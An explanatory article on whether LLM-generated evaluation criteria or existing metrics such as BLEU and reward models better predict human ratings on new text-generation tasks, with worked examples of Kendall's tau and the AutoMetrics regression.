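# Do generated criteria or existing metrics better predict human preference on new tasks?

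## What is being compared, and what does it mean to predict human preference?

Automatic evaluation uses a program instead of human readers to score machine-written text. Researchers in natural language generation, the study of programs that write, have relied on it for over twenty years because human ratings are slow and expensive. An automatic score is useful only to the extent that it matches the human judgments it replaces. For an established task such as translation, a developer can choose from dozens of published scoring functions. For a task that nobody has evaluated before, the developer can borrow one of those functions, or have a language model write criteria for the new task and use a second model call to apply them.

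Suppose a team has an AI travel planner that turns users' requests into itineraries. A few dozen users have rated their results from 1 to 5, but nobody has published a metric for travel plans. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of data, with 72 rated examples from a travel-planning task. One user wanted to see Hong Kong cheaply, received a list of Michelin-starred restaurants, and gave it a 1. A five-day Kauai itinerary on a student budget got a 2, as did a reply that only asked someone going to Yangzhou how long they would stay. The team needs a function that takes a request and a plan and returns a number, with higher numbers for the plans that users like better.

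### Metrics that already exist

The oldest family counts the words that an output shares with a reference, meaning a model answer that a person wrote. Its best-known member is BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was made for machine translation. BLEU takes the share of the output's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄), and combines them:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼, where BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c))

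Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference, so BP lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "take the ferry to the island and eat lunch at the pier", and the planner writes "catch a boat to the island and have lunch by the harbour". The output matches 6 of 12 words, 3 of 11 two-word sequences, 2 of 10 three-word sequences and 1 of 9 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of about 0.23. If the planner instead copies the reference but ends with "at the airport", BLEU is about 0.90, even though the advice is much worse.

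Embedding metrics give credit for similar words as well as identical ones. BERTScore, from 2020, uses the language model BERT to turn each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. It matches each word in the text and the reference with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, so "boat" earns credit for "ferry". The score still measures closeness to a reference. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of how well automatic metrics agree with people, points out that embedding metrics can rate two sentences as similar when a single "not" reverses the meaning.

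Some metrics need no reference. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level (FKGL) is a readability formula from 1975:

FKGL = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The result estimates the US school grade a reader needs to understand the text. A low number is good for simplified text, but for a travel plan it is hard to say whether lower or higher is better, or whether it matters.

Reward models are the newest family and, for open-ended tasks, the most serious competitor to generated criteria. A reward model is a language model that developers have trained on human preferences to output a single score r. In the usual set-up the probability that people prefer output A to output B is

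P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people actually made. This takes a lot of data. One of the reward models that Ryan and colleagues used learned from a set of roughly 80,000 comparisons.

MetricBank, their pool of existing metrics, has 48 members, 29 of which need a reference. The travel team has no reference plans, so it can use only the other 19. Writing reference plans would not help much, since two good plans for a trip to Hong Kong may have hardly a sentence in common.

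### Judges and generated criteria

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an output or to choose between two. The simplest prompt just repeats the question that the human raters answered. Ryan and colleagues had the model rate travel plans on the same scale the users had, from "extremely dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied", with no guidance on what makes a plan satisfying.

A generated metric is more specific. A language model receives a description of the task, along with some outputs that people rated high and some that they rated low, and proposes qualities on which the two groups differ. Each quality becomes a criterion, and an LLM judge scores every output on it. For the travel data, the criteria proposed by the open-weight model Qwen3-32B included "Feasibility and Realism" (whether the time, distances and number of activities are realistic) and one about the choice of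 lodging. A rubric also describes each score. In the rubric for local culture, a plan with no local experiences gets a 1, while a 5 requires at least five such experiences and three or more links to local events or businesses. The requirement for links is the model's guess, because a user's rating doesn't show whether links affected it.

Existing metrics apply a standard that somebody set before the task came along, while generated metrics apply one made for the task. The technology can be the same, since a reward model and an LLM judge are both language models. People sometimes call existing metrics "benchmark metrics", which here means scoring functions like BLEU, although a benchmark more commonly means a set of test questions.

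### What people's ratings record

"Human preference" sounds like one quantity, but developers collect it in several forms, and each form drops something.

A rating from 1 to 5 gives some indication of how good the rater finds a response, but one user's 3 is another's 4, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Thumbs up or down is easier to collect but doesn't record degree. For a set of product descriptions in Ryan and colleagues' data, the question was "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?", so a barely acceptable text counts the same as a superb one.

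Researchers can infer preference from people's behaviour instead of asking for their opinions. For example, a coding assistant can log whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, which takes no extra effort from anyone. But a programmer may reject correct code because she has already typed half of it, or accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

The last common form is a choice between two outputs. This avoids the problem of raters using scales differently, but it doesn't show how good either output is, since one of two terrible plans still wins. Unless raters also report how strong their preference is, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

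None of the four records a reason. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of the field, also writes that rating scales seem to work less well now that model-written text is fluent and its faults lie in accuracy or fit to the context. He adds that paid online raters may use a language model to do the rating, and that more evaluations now ask knowledgeable people to mark specific problems instead. It also matters whose preference is being predicted. Oliva and colleagues cite a comparison by Bavaresco and colleagues across 20 datasets, in which language models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. For example, a metric that predicts what travellers like might be bad at predicting what a travel agent would approve.

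### Kendall's τ, worked by hand

The usual measure of agreement between a metric and a set of ratings is Kendall's τ. It looks only at order. Take every possible pair of outputs and count the pairs that the metric and the people order the same way (C, for concordant) and those that they order in opposite ways (D, for discordant). If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

This runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement, and unrelated orderings average 0. Five invented travel plans show the arithmetic:

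| Plan | User rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.71 |
| B | 4 | 0.78 |
| C | 3 | 0.52 |
| D | 2 | 0.30 |
| E | 1 | 0.60 |

Five plans make ten pairs. The metric gets three of them wrong, because it puts B above A and puts E above both C and D. It gets the other seven right, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

τ is easier to understand when converted to p, the share of pairs the metric orders correctly. Then τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (τ + 1)/2, which gives 70% in the example. A τ of 0.15 means the metric orders 57.5% of pairs correctly, not much better than chance, and a τ of 0.43 means it orders about 72% correctly.

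Ryan and colleagues chose τ because it doesn't require scores to follow a particular distribution. It can be calculated the same way for a metric that runs from 0 to 1 and a reward model that outputs −14 or 9.

### Ties, and a ceiling of about 0.71

Real ratings are full of ties. If 50 of 100 product descriptions get a thumbs up and 50 a thumbs down, only the 2,500 pairs with one of each have an order at all, out of 4,950. The most common way to deal with this is a variant called τ-b, which SciPy, a standard Python library, computes by default:

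τ-b = (C − D) / √(pairs not tied in the ratings × pairs not tied in the scores)

If a metric gives all 100 descriptions different scores and places every good one above every bad one, then C = 2,500 and D = 0, so τ-b = 2,500/√(2,500 × 4,950), or about 0.71. No metric with distinct scores can do better on these labels. With 80 good descriptions and 20 bad ones, the maximum falls to about 0.57. For ratings from 1 to 5, with all five levels equally common, it is about 0.89.

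The same τ can stand for different degrees of success, depending on ties. A τ-b of 0.35 against balanced yes/no labels means that the metric ranks the good description above the bad one in about 75% of pairs that contain one of each. With no ties in the labels or the metric's scores, 0.35 means that the metric orders 67.5% of all pairs correctly. A lower τ on one task therefore doesn't show that metrics work worse there than on another.

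Even within a single task, comparing a finely graded metric with a yes/no judge by τ-b is not quite fair. The ceiling of 0.71 holds for metrics whose scores are all different, whereas a judge that answers only 1 or 0 has ties of its own and reaches a τ-b of 1 if its answers match the labels exactly. Agreement on open-ended tasks is typically modest, though, so neither comes near its ceiling.

### Preference accuracy

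When people have chosen between two outputs, the natural measure is preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the output that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. Preference accuracy is calculated the same way as the share (τ + 1)/2, but usually from different kinds of pairs. In a preference dataset, both outputs normally answer the same request. In the travel data, τ also includes pairs such as a plan for Hong Kong and a plan for Kauai, rated by different users. A metric could do well on one kind of pair and poorly on the other, so 70% accuracy on paired answers and a τ of 0.4 on separate ratings are only loosely comparable.

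Disagreement among people also limits how high an evaluator can score on this measure. If four in five people prefer the first output in every pair, an evaluator can match a randomly chosen person at most 80% of the time, by always siding with the majority.

### What counts as a new task

Ryan and colleagues call a task in-distribution if their pool includes a metric designed to evaluate it directly, and out-of-distribution if the pool has no such metric. They tested five main tasks.

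| Dataset | What people judged | Rated outputs | Human signal | Metric designed for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | Simplified sentences | 360 | 1–100 rating | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot answers | 20,324 | 1–5 rating | Yes |
| EvalGen | Product descriptions | 100 | Good or bad | No |
| RealHumanEval | Code suggestions | 5,204 | Accepted or rejected | No |
| CoGym | Travel plans | 72 | 1–5 rating | No |

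Here "out-of-distribution" describes tasks that the existing metrics were not designed for, whereas in machine learning it usually describes data that differ from a model's training data. The reward models in the pool were trained on broad collections of preferences, some of which may well concern holidays or Python, so a "new task" may not be entirely new to every existing metric.

To interpret a result, readers also need to know which of three portions of the rated data it comes from. Developers fit a method on the training data, for example by working out how much weight each metric deserves. They compare versions of the method on the development data and keep the best. They use the test data only at the end. A result on development data can overstate how well the method works, because the developers picked the version that did well there. Ryan and colleagues made all their design choices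 using only development data. New tasks have little rated data to divide. The researchers had 37 travel plans and 57 product descriptions for training, which left at most 35 plans and 43 descriptions for development and testing combined.

### How the older metrics have done

Researchers reused metrics on new tasks long before language models could write criteria. In *A Tutorial on Evaluation Metrics used in Natural Language Generation*, Khapra and Sai (2021) describe how researchers adopted BLEU and similar word-overlap metrics, such as ROUGE, for question generation and image captioning because they had nothing more relevant. They did this even though the metrics were heavily criticized and agreed poorly with human judgments.

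In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences, 102 of which evaluated a system. They counted 634 uses of automatic metrics under 283 different names. BLEU and ROUGE were the most common, with 95 and 92 uses. The papers gave no reason for the choice of metric in about 77% of cases, and cited earlier work that had used it in roughly another 10%. Agreement with human judgment was among the reasons given for only five metrics. About half of the papers had both automatic scores and human ratings, but most of those did not check whether the two agreed.

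Ryan and colleagues took 28 of their 48 existing metrics from the most popular families in this survey, so most of the pool they compared with generated criteria reflects what researchers habitually used. They also added eight metrics from recent work, including four reward models.

Agreement between such metrics and people varies enough across studies to make borrowing a metric risky. Oliva and colleagues trace the case of ROUGE, which has variants for single words, pairs and longer runs. On news summaries, Rankel and colleagues found in 2013 that the single-word variant was the weakest and the four-word variant the strongest. Cohan and Goharian (2016) got the best agreement on summaries of scientific articles from longer runs, particularly three-word runs. A year later, Peyrard and colleagues found the single-word variant best on another dataset. Agreement also depends on the quality of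 the systems, since word-overlap metrics are better at spotting bad systems than at telling a decent one from a good one. In one comparison by Goyal and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, while reference-based metrics tended to favor those of other systems.

Oliva and colleagues also report that metrics are better at ranking whole systems, using scores averaged over many outputs, than at ranking single outputs. The travel team needs to rank single outputs, because it wants to know which of two plans is better. The review finds that agreement with human judgments is higher for LLM judges than for older metrics, though it is still low to moderate and varies widely. It looks mainly at judges that compare an output with a reference, so it is weak evidence about criteria that a model writes for a task without a reference.

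Researchers have adopted LLM judges faster than they have checked them against human ratings. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation at 43%. BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared their LLM judges with human ratings. For long texts, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found LLM judges in half of the hand-annotated papers, and a fifth of those papers used the judges on some qualities that no human had rated.

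## How are metrics generated for a task and combined into one score?

AutoMetrics uses human ratings to choose and weight metrics for a new task. First, a language model writes metrics for the task. A search then narrows the pool of existing and generated metrics, and a regression on the ratings selects five and weights them. Finally, the program writes a report. The travel team ends up with one function that takes a request and a plan and returns a score.

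### Writing metrics from good and bad examples

The program first sorts the rated outputs into good and bad ones and asks a language model for "axes of variation" that could explain the difference. The model lists the axes in order of importance, each with a name and a one-sentence explanation. One axis for the travel plans was "Accommodation Options", which the model explained as recommending a range of lodging, such as luxury hotels, hostels or ryokans (traditional Japanese inns).

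An axis becomes a metric when it goes into a judge's prompt with the task description, the output and a suggested range. The judge returns a whole number from 1 to 5. A default run makes ten of these single-criterion metrics and five rubrics. To write each rubric, the language model uses the good and bad examples again and describes what an output must contain to earn each score.

Those descriptions can include odd details from the examples. In the travel rubric for local culture, the description for a score of 2 covers plans that fail to mention "KFC for Christmas", a Japanese custom, and the one for a score of 3 gives a visit to a monkey park as a typical local experience. The example trips evidently included a winter holiday in Japan. An LLM judge can probably ignore these details when it scores a trip to Hong Kong, but they stay in its prompt.

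The last two generated metrics depend more directly on the ratings. One is a judge whose prompt includes example outputs and the scores people gave them. To choose the examples, the program divides the rated outputs into five groups from worst to best and calculates how many examples fit in the prompt. It then draws five random sets, each spread evenly over the groups, and keeps the one that brings the judge closest to the human ratings in the training data. The chosen set had nine examples in one run on travel plans and four in one run on product descriptions.

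The other is a judge whose instructions come from MIPROv2, a program that rewrites prompts and selects examples to improve a model's results on a given dataset. For example, its prompt for judging code suggestions described the judge as an expert reviewer in a "high-stakes software engineering environment" where one mistake could be catastrophic, and mentioned medical devices and autonomous vehicles. The judge only had to predict whether a programmer had accepted the suggestion.

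| Generated metric | Number per run | What the judge's prompt contains | Fitted to the ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single criterion | 10 | A name and one sentence | No |
| Rubric | 5 | A description of each score from 1 to 5 | No |
| Judge with examples | 1 | Outputs with their human scores | Yes |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 1 | Rewritten instructions, sometimes with examples | Yes |

For the ten criteria and five rubrics, the program uses the ratings only to separate good examples from bad ones, and it doesn't check whether a criterion agrees with the ratings until the regression. The two fitted judges have an advantage in the regression because the program has already tuned them to the same training ratings. Some of their apparent agreement may therefore not carry over to new outputs, especially for the judge whose prompt contains the right answers for some of the training examples.

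Ryan and colleagues tried four other formats that they left out of the default mix. In one, the language model turns each axis into a short Python program that calculates a score without a judge. Another fine-tunes a small language model on the ratings. They chose the mix of 17 after comparing the formats on about 30 combinations of task and rating.

### How they chose the existing metrics

Ryan and colleagues implemented 28 metrics from the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, choosing the top metrics from the 16 most popular of its 34 metric families. They added 12 more to cover the remaining text-generation metrics in four existing software collections.

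They picked the last eight metrics individually. Three are general reward models that did well on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, and a fourth reward model scores the steps of mathematical solutions. Three are small, fast classifiers that detect toxic language, educational value and content unsuitable for work. The last, LENS-SALSA, rates simplified sentences. They included it as one of the best metrics available for SimpEval, the dataset of simplified sentences among their five test tasks, but they had no comparable metric to add for travel plans.

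Besides the four reward models and three classifiers, the 19 metrics that work without a reference include a readability formula, a second toxicity detector, a sentiment classifier, two checks of factual consistency and a measure of how varied the vocabulary is. A travel planner that never writes anything toxic will get much the same toxicity score for every plan. The general reward models seem the most plausible predictors of a traveller's satisfaction.

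### Metric cards and the search

Running every metric on every output would be expensive. The largest reward model in MetricBank needs about 130 GB of graphics memory, more than a typical graphics card has, although BLEU needs no graphics card. Generated metrics also cost money because each one calls a language model for every output, so scoring the 37 training plans with 17 judges takes 629 calls. Ryan and colleagues therefore use a search to discard the least relevant metrics before running any of them.

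The search uses metric cards, which document every metric, existing or generated. They are modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with machine-learning models. Each card describes how the metric works, its range of scores, the tasks it suits, how to run it and how it can fail. It also lists related metrics, further reading and the card's authors. In the card for BLEU, for example, Ryan and colleagues recommend the metric for tasks such as translation and advise against using it for storytelling or dialogue. They drafted this card with ChatGPT and then reviewed it. In their prompt for drafting cards, they instruct the model to leave gaps where the source material lacks the information.

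The search treats the cards as documents and the description of the task as the query. ColBERT, a search model, matches each word of the query to the word in a card with the most similar vector, much as BERTScore does, and adds up the similarities. A language model then ranks ColBERT's shortlist of cards by relevance to the task and to the rating that the team wants to predict. The top k metrics go on to the regression, with k = 30 by default.

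At this stage, neither ColBERT nor the language model uses the human ratings or any metric's scores, so a metric with a good description can pass even if it doesn't work on the task.

Ryan and colleagues tested the search on existing metrics by running all of MetricBank on the development data, identifying the metrics that agreed best with people, and measuring how many of them each of seven search methods found. ColBERT followed by a language model came first, or tied for first, on 14 of 16 measures. But when Qwen3-32B did the ranking, the first five results contained only about a third of the best metrics, and the first 20 contained about 69%. An ordinary keyword search found 79% in its first 20. A metric's description evidently gives only a rough idea of how well the metric will predict ratings.

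The cards still help. When Ryan and colleagues replaced them with one-sentence descriptions and kept the best 20 metrics, the final τ fell on all five tasks, by 0.01 or less on three but by about 0.05 on chatbot answers and nearly 0.10 on product descriptions.

With the default k, the search removes few metrics when a task has no references. The travel team would lose only six of its 36 candidates (19 existing and 17 generated metrics). A task with references has 65 candidates, and the search removes more than half of them.

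The default settings leave out MetricBank for small datasets, because Ryan and colleagues found that existing metrics can hurt the prediction when there are few ratings to choose them by. The limit is fewer than 80 training ratings in the paper, but 100 rows or fewer in the documentation for their released code. Under either rule, the travel team would use only the 17 generated metrics.

### How the regression sets the weights

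The remaining metrics use different scales. A judge gives a score from 1 to 5, while a reward model might output −14. The program converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the metric's average and dividing by its standard deviation. For every metric, a z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above that metric's average.

The next step is partial least squares (PLS), which looks for a weighted sum of the metrics that varies as closely as possible with the ratings. With a single rating to predict, as del Val, Berrendero and Suárez (2023) explain, PLS builds components, which are weighted sums chosen to have the largest possible covariance with it. AutoMetrics uses just one component. If X is the table of z-scores, with a row for each output and a column for each metric, and y is the list of human ratings, the weights are

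w* = the w that maximises cov(Xw, y)², subject to w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d² = 1

where d is the number of metrics. The condition on the squares is necessary because otherwise the covariance could grow without limit just by making all the weights bigger.

This has a simple solution. The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances:

cov(Xw, y) = w₁ cov(x₁, y) + w₂ cov(x₂, y) + … + w_d cov(x_d, y)

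For weights of fixed total length, the sum is largest when they are proportional to the covariances. Since every column has a standard deviation of 1, cov(x_j, y) equals the correlation r_j between metric j and the ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. That last number is the same for every metric and cancels out, which leaves

w_j = r_j / √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²)

So each metric's weight is its correlation with the ratings in the training data, divided by a common factor. (Reversing all the signs would give the same squared covariance, but also the same predictions after the last step of the regression.)

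Suppose three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 with the users' ratings. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, and the square root of 0.26 is about 0.51. Dividing each correlation by this gives weights of about 0.78, 0.59 and −0.20. Now take a new plan with z-scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 on the three metrics. Its combined score is

t = 0.78 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.5 + (−0.20) × (−1) ≈ 1.3

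The below-average score on the last metric raises the total, because that metric has a negative weight.

The regression then uses t to predict how far a rating is from the average, ŷ = βt, where β = (t·y)/(t·t) over the training outputs. Multiplying by β doesn't change the order of the plans, so it doesn't affect Kendall's τ.

Ryan and colleagues chose PLS because there may be nearly as many metrics as ratings, or more, and many of the metrics overlap. Ordinary regression estimates each metric's contribution while holding the others fixed. With 30 metrics, it would have to account for 435 correlations between pairs of metrics, which is a lot to estimate from 37 travel plans. One-component PLS needs only the 30 correlations between the metrics and the ratings. The released code also offers other methods, such as ridge regression and lasso, which limit the size of the weights in other ways.

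One-component PLS is simple, but it counts overlapping metrics twice. With only the two metrics whose correlations are 0.4 and 0.3, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6. If the pool also contains an exact copy of the stronger metric, the weights become 0.62 for each copy and 0.47 for the other metric. The copies' combined weight is 1.25, so the quality they measure counts about 2.7 times as much as the other quality, up from 1.3 times. Real pools contain near-copies, as the travel plans below show.

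The program first fits the regression on all 30 metrics, ranks them by absolute weight, and keeps the top n (5 by default). Because the weights are proportional to the correlations, the default keeps the five metrics with the strongest correlations in the training data, positive or negative. The ranking does not favour metrics that add information the others miss. The program then refits the regression on those five. With one component, their relative weights stay the same.

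Using five metrics is a compromise. Ryan and colleagues compared 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 metrics on the development data. Five was not the best number for any of the five tasks, but no other number did well on all of them. Using more metrics makes every future evaluation more expensive, and with only one or three, results varied more between runs on some tasks.

### Which negative weights survive

After the second fit, the program deletes any generated metric with a negative weight because, according to Ryan and colleagues, generated metrics "are designed to target positive correlation". For example, the language model wrote "Feasibility and Realism" as a quality that good plans have. A negative weight on that metric is more likely to come from chance, or from the judge applying the criterion badly, than from travellers preferring unrealistic plans.

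Existing metrics keep their negative weights, which may be correct when a lower value is better. Ryan and colleagues give the example of length, which can decrease as conciseness increases. Similarly, a lower Flesch–Kincaid grade level means the text is easier to read.

In the three-metric example, the metric with a correlation of −0.1 is dropped if it is a generated metric, but kept with a weight of −0.20 if it is an existing one.

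The exemption covers more metrics than the reason for it justifies. Developers train reward models so that a higher score means a better answer, so a negative weight on a reward model is as suspicious as one on a generated criterion. The program keeps the negative weight anyway, only because the reward model existed before the task.

The filter sometimes leaves fewer than five metrics. In a separate experiment, Ryan and colleagues applied AutoMetrics to an AI assistant for airline customers, using eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. The regression picked five generated metrics, and the filter removed two. The remaining three are judges. One checks whether the assistant follows the airline's policies, one whether it applies membership benefits correctly, and one whether it hands over to a human at the right moments. Ryan and colleagues point out that metrics based on so few tasks are likely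 to reflect peculiarities of the data, and they recommend that a person also review the selection.

### What the procedure picked

The last step is a report for the developers. It lists the chosen metrics with their coefficients and their correlation with the ratings, along with running times, robustness checks and feedback on individual outputs. If the correlation isn't statistically significant, the report includes a warning. Developers can also read the reasoning that the judge produced before each score. The combined metric comes as Python code that they can run on new outputs.

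Ryan and colleagues print the selection from one run per task. Here are two of them, both with Qwen3-32B as the model that writes and applies the criteria:

| Task | Selected metric | Kind | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | Audience Appropriateness | Single criterion | 1.71 |
| | Conciseness | Single criterion | 1.67 |
| | Readability Score | Single criterion | 1.66 |
| | Clarity and Readability | Rubric | 1.63 |
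| | ParaScoreFree | Existing metric | −1.61 |
| Product descriptions | Formatting Compliance | Single criterion | 0.114 |
| | Judge with examples | Fitted judge | 0.102 |
| | Call to Action Strength | Single criterion | 0.075 |
| | Customer Review Integration | Rubric | 0.075 |
| | Avoidance of Weaknesses | Single criterion | 0.065 |

A coefficient is the metric's weight times β. It is the change in the predicted rating when the metric's score rises by one standard deviation. The coefficients for simplification are larger only because those ratings run from 1 to 100, while product descriptions are rated 0 or 1.

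Within each task, the coefficients are proportional to the correlations in the training data. For product descriptions, the correlation for formatting was about 1.75 times the correlation for avoiding weaknesses. For simplification, all five correlations were almost equally strong, so the combined score is nearly an unweighted average of the five z-scores, with the sign of ParaScoreFree reversed.

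ParaScoreFree is a paraphrase metric that gives a high score to a sentence that keeps the meaning of the original but changes the wording. A higher score predicted a lower rating here, even though the instructions asked raters to look for simplified sentences that preserve the meaning. Ryan and colleagues don't explain this negative weight. Raters may have disliked sentences that strayed far from the original wording, in which case the weight is useful. It could also come from something peculiar to these sentences, in which case it would make scores for other sentences less accurate. We can't tell which from the coefficient alone. The filter would have removed the same metric if a language model had written it for the task.

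In the same run, the language model described the "Readability Score" as measuring ease of reading with standard formulas, such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. MetricBank contains that formula, which a computer can calculate exactly, but the five selected metrics include the LLM judge's impression of readability instead of the formula.

The criteria for product descriptions mostly repeat the instructions given to the writing model. Its prompt asked for a call to action and supplied customer reviews to work from, and two of the five metrics check how well the description handles these. "Avoidance of Weaknesses" rewards descriptions that leave out a product's drawbacks and penalises phrases such as "may clog pores", although a shopper might well want to know about such drawbacks. The criterion predicts the preferences of raters who were judging the texts as marketing copy, rather than those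 of shoppers.

Another run on the same data gave a different list. The opening illustration in the conference version of Ryan and colleagues' paper shows five metrics, including search-engine optimisation, tone of voice and the judge with an optimised prompt. Both lists contain the judge with examples and a penalty for mentioning weaknesses, but little else is shared. Several criteria can evidently predict the same ratings about equally well, so a team should be careful about treating either list as what its users care about. *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026), from American Express, where some of the researchers work, overstates what the output shows by calling it a breakdown of why a system performs well or poorly. The weights record which criteria went along with high ratings in a small sample, and a criterion can do that without being the reason for the ratings.

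For travel plans, all five selected metrics were generated. Two of them, a rubric for "Cultural and Local Integration" and a criterion for "Cultural and Local Experiences", measure almost the same thing. Their coefficients are the two largest (0.196 and 0.193) and make up 43% of the total. Local culture therefore counts for more than twice as much as feasibility (0.162), even though each of the two culture metrics has only a moderately higher correlation with the ratings than feasibility does. A plan that scores one standard deviation above average on all five metrics gets a predicted rating about 0.9 points above average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

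Code suggestions and chatbot answers had far more ratings, and existing metrics were selected for both. For code, two reward models had the largest coefficients, ahead of criteria for readability and modularity. For chatbot answers, reward models ranked first and third.

Ryan and colleagues also counted the metrics selected in the 25 runs of their main test with Qwen3-32B, five on each of the five datasets. Of the 125 selected metrics, 103 were generated. If the default for small datasets applied to these runs, the ten on travel plans and product descriptions had no existing metrics to choose from, and existing metrics took 22 of the 75 places in the other runs. Twenty of those 22 were reward models. These counts don't prove that generated metrics predict better, because metrics are selected for their correlation in the training data, and the generated ones include two that the program had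 already fitted to that data. Ryan and colleagues conclude that most of MetricBank is unnecessary and suggest searching mainly among generated metrics, a few important reward models and some other model-based metrics such as ParaScoreFree.

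## Which did better when tested side by side?

A generated metric can have a large weight in the regression and still predict new ratings badly. Ryan and colleagues tested prediction directly in two experiments. In one, they gave AutoMetrics only existing metrics, only generated metrics, or both, and compared the results on development data. In the other, they compared the complete method with five competitors on test data.

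### The five datasets

Existing metrics should have their best chance on SimpEval, the dataset of 360 simplified sentences. It is the only one of the five datasets with references, so all 48 metrics in MetricBank can score it. They include LENS, which comes from the same paper as SimpEval.

The other four datasets have no references, which leaves 19 existing metrics. HelpSteer2 contains 20,324 chatbot answers that people scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The main comparisons use only helpfulness. Rating chatbot answers is also a familiar task, since developers build general reward models for it.

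The other three tasks are new: EvalGen's 100 product descriptions, RealHumanEval's 5,204 code suggestions and Co-Gym's 72 travel plans. For Co-Gym, the main comparisons use users' ratings of the finished plan, though users also rated the assistant and its communication.

### Three pools on the development data

All three versions used Qwen3-32B, kept at most 30 metrics after the search and combined the best five by regression. Only the pool differed. These are the average values of Kendall's τ over five runs, with the 95% intervals that Ryan and colleagues report:

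| Dataset | New task? | Existing only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | No | 0.238 ± 0.04 | 0.276 ± 0.03 | 0.275 ± 0.02 |
| HelpSteer2 | No | 0.376 ± 0.00 | 0.308 ± 0.01 | 0.387 ± 0.00 |
| EvalGen | Yes | 0.389 ± 0.00 | 0.503 ± 0.03 | 0.474 ± 0.03 |
| RealHumanEval | Yes | 0.155 ± 0.00 | 0.132 ± 0.00 | 0.152 ± 0.01 |
| Co-Gym | Yes | 0.258 ± 0.00 | 0.433 ± 0.04 | 0.329 ± 0.02 |

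Generated metrics beat existing ones on three of the five datasets. The results don't split by whether the task was new. Existing metrics did better on code suggestions, a new task, and generated metrics did better on simplified sentences, even though the existing metrics included some designed for that task.

The amount of data fits the results better. Existing metrics won on the two datasets with thousands of ratings, and generated metrics won on the three with 360 or fewer. Ryan and colleagues suspect that irrelevant existing metrics get into the regression when the sample is small. Five datasets are too few to settle whether the amount of data is the reason, because a reward model also had the largest coefficient in the example runs on both large datasets.

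The pool that mixed generated and existing metrics came first only on HelpSteer2, where it beat existing metrics alone by 0.011. Ryan and colleagues conclude that both kinds of metric help, since the mixed pool was always best or second-best, but there were three pools, so this just means it never came last. On travel plans, adding existing metrics to the generated ones lowered τ by 0.104.

The generated pool also contains two judges that the program fits to the ratings, so a win for the pool can't be credited to written criteria alone. Ryan and colleagues tested each format separately on development data. With Qwen3-32B, single criteria reached a τ of 0.429 on travel plans, while the judge with examples reached 0.558 and the judge with an optimised prompt reached 0.518. On product descriptions, the criteria did best with 0.343, against 0.145 for the judge with examples and 0.216 for the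 judge with an optimised prompt. The product description figures may be wrong, though, because Ryan and colleagues print the same eight results for a medical task, and one row is probably a copy of the other.

### The competitors

For the final test, Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with what they call the best existing metric, the single metric with the highest τ on the development data. It may not be the best one on the test data. For travel plans, they chose among 19 metrics using fewer than 35 plans, so they could easily have picked the wrong one.

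The second competitor is a plain LLM judge. Its prompt repeats the instructions given to the human raters. These instructions vary a lot in detail from task to task. For simplified sentences, the prompt describes five points on the scale and gives three examples. For chatbot answers, it describes every score. For product descriptions and code suggestions, it is a single yes-or-no question.

DnA-Eval, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, also generates criteria, but without human ratings. A language model lists three qualities for judging the response to a user's request and gives each a weight. For a cheap trip to Hong Kong, the qualities might be cost, variety and accuracy, weighted 50%, 30% and 20%. An LLM judge then scores the response on each quality, and the weighted scores are combined into one.

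The fourth baseline is ModernBERT-large, a small language model that Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the ratings directly. They made three passes through the training data in batches of 16, which comes to only nine updates for the 37 travel plans. The model did badly even on HelpSteer2, which has far more ratings (τ of 0.039), so beating it is weak evidence for generated criteria.

### MetaMetrics

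The last method compared, *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), uses human ratings to learn how to combine several existing metrics into one score. It first converts every metric to a scale from 0 to 1, then combines them in one of two ways.

The simpler way is a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁ŷ₁ + w₂ŷ₂ + … + w_Nŷ_N

where ŷ₁ to ŷ_N are the scores from the N metrics. A search program tries a set of weights and measures how well the resulting score agrees with the human ratings. It uses the results so far to decide which weights to try next.

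The other way is XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree splits the outputs by thresholds, such as a BERTScore above 0.6, and corrects some of the errors left by earlier trees. Trees can represent relationships that a weighted sum can't, such as length mattering only when the text is fluent. But they need a lot of data. A tree with three levels of splits has up to eight end points, so 37 travel plans would leave fewer than five at each, on average.

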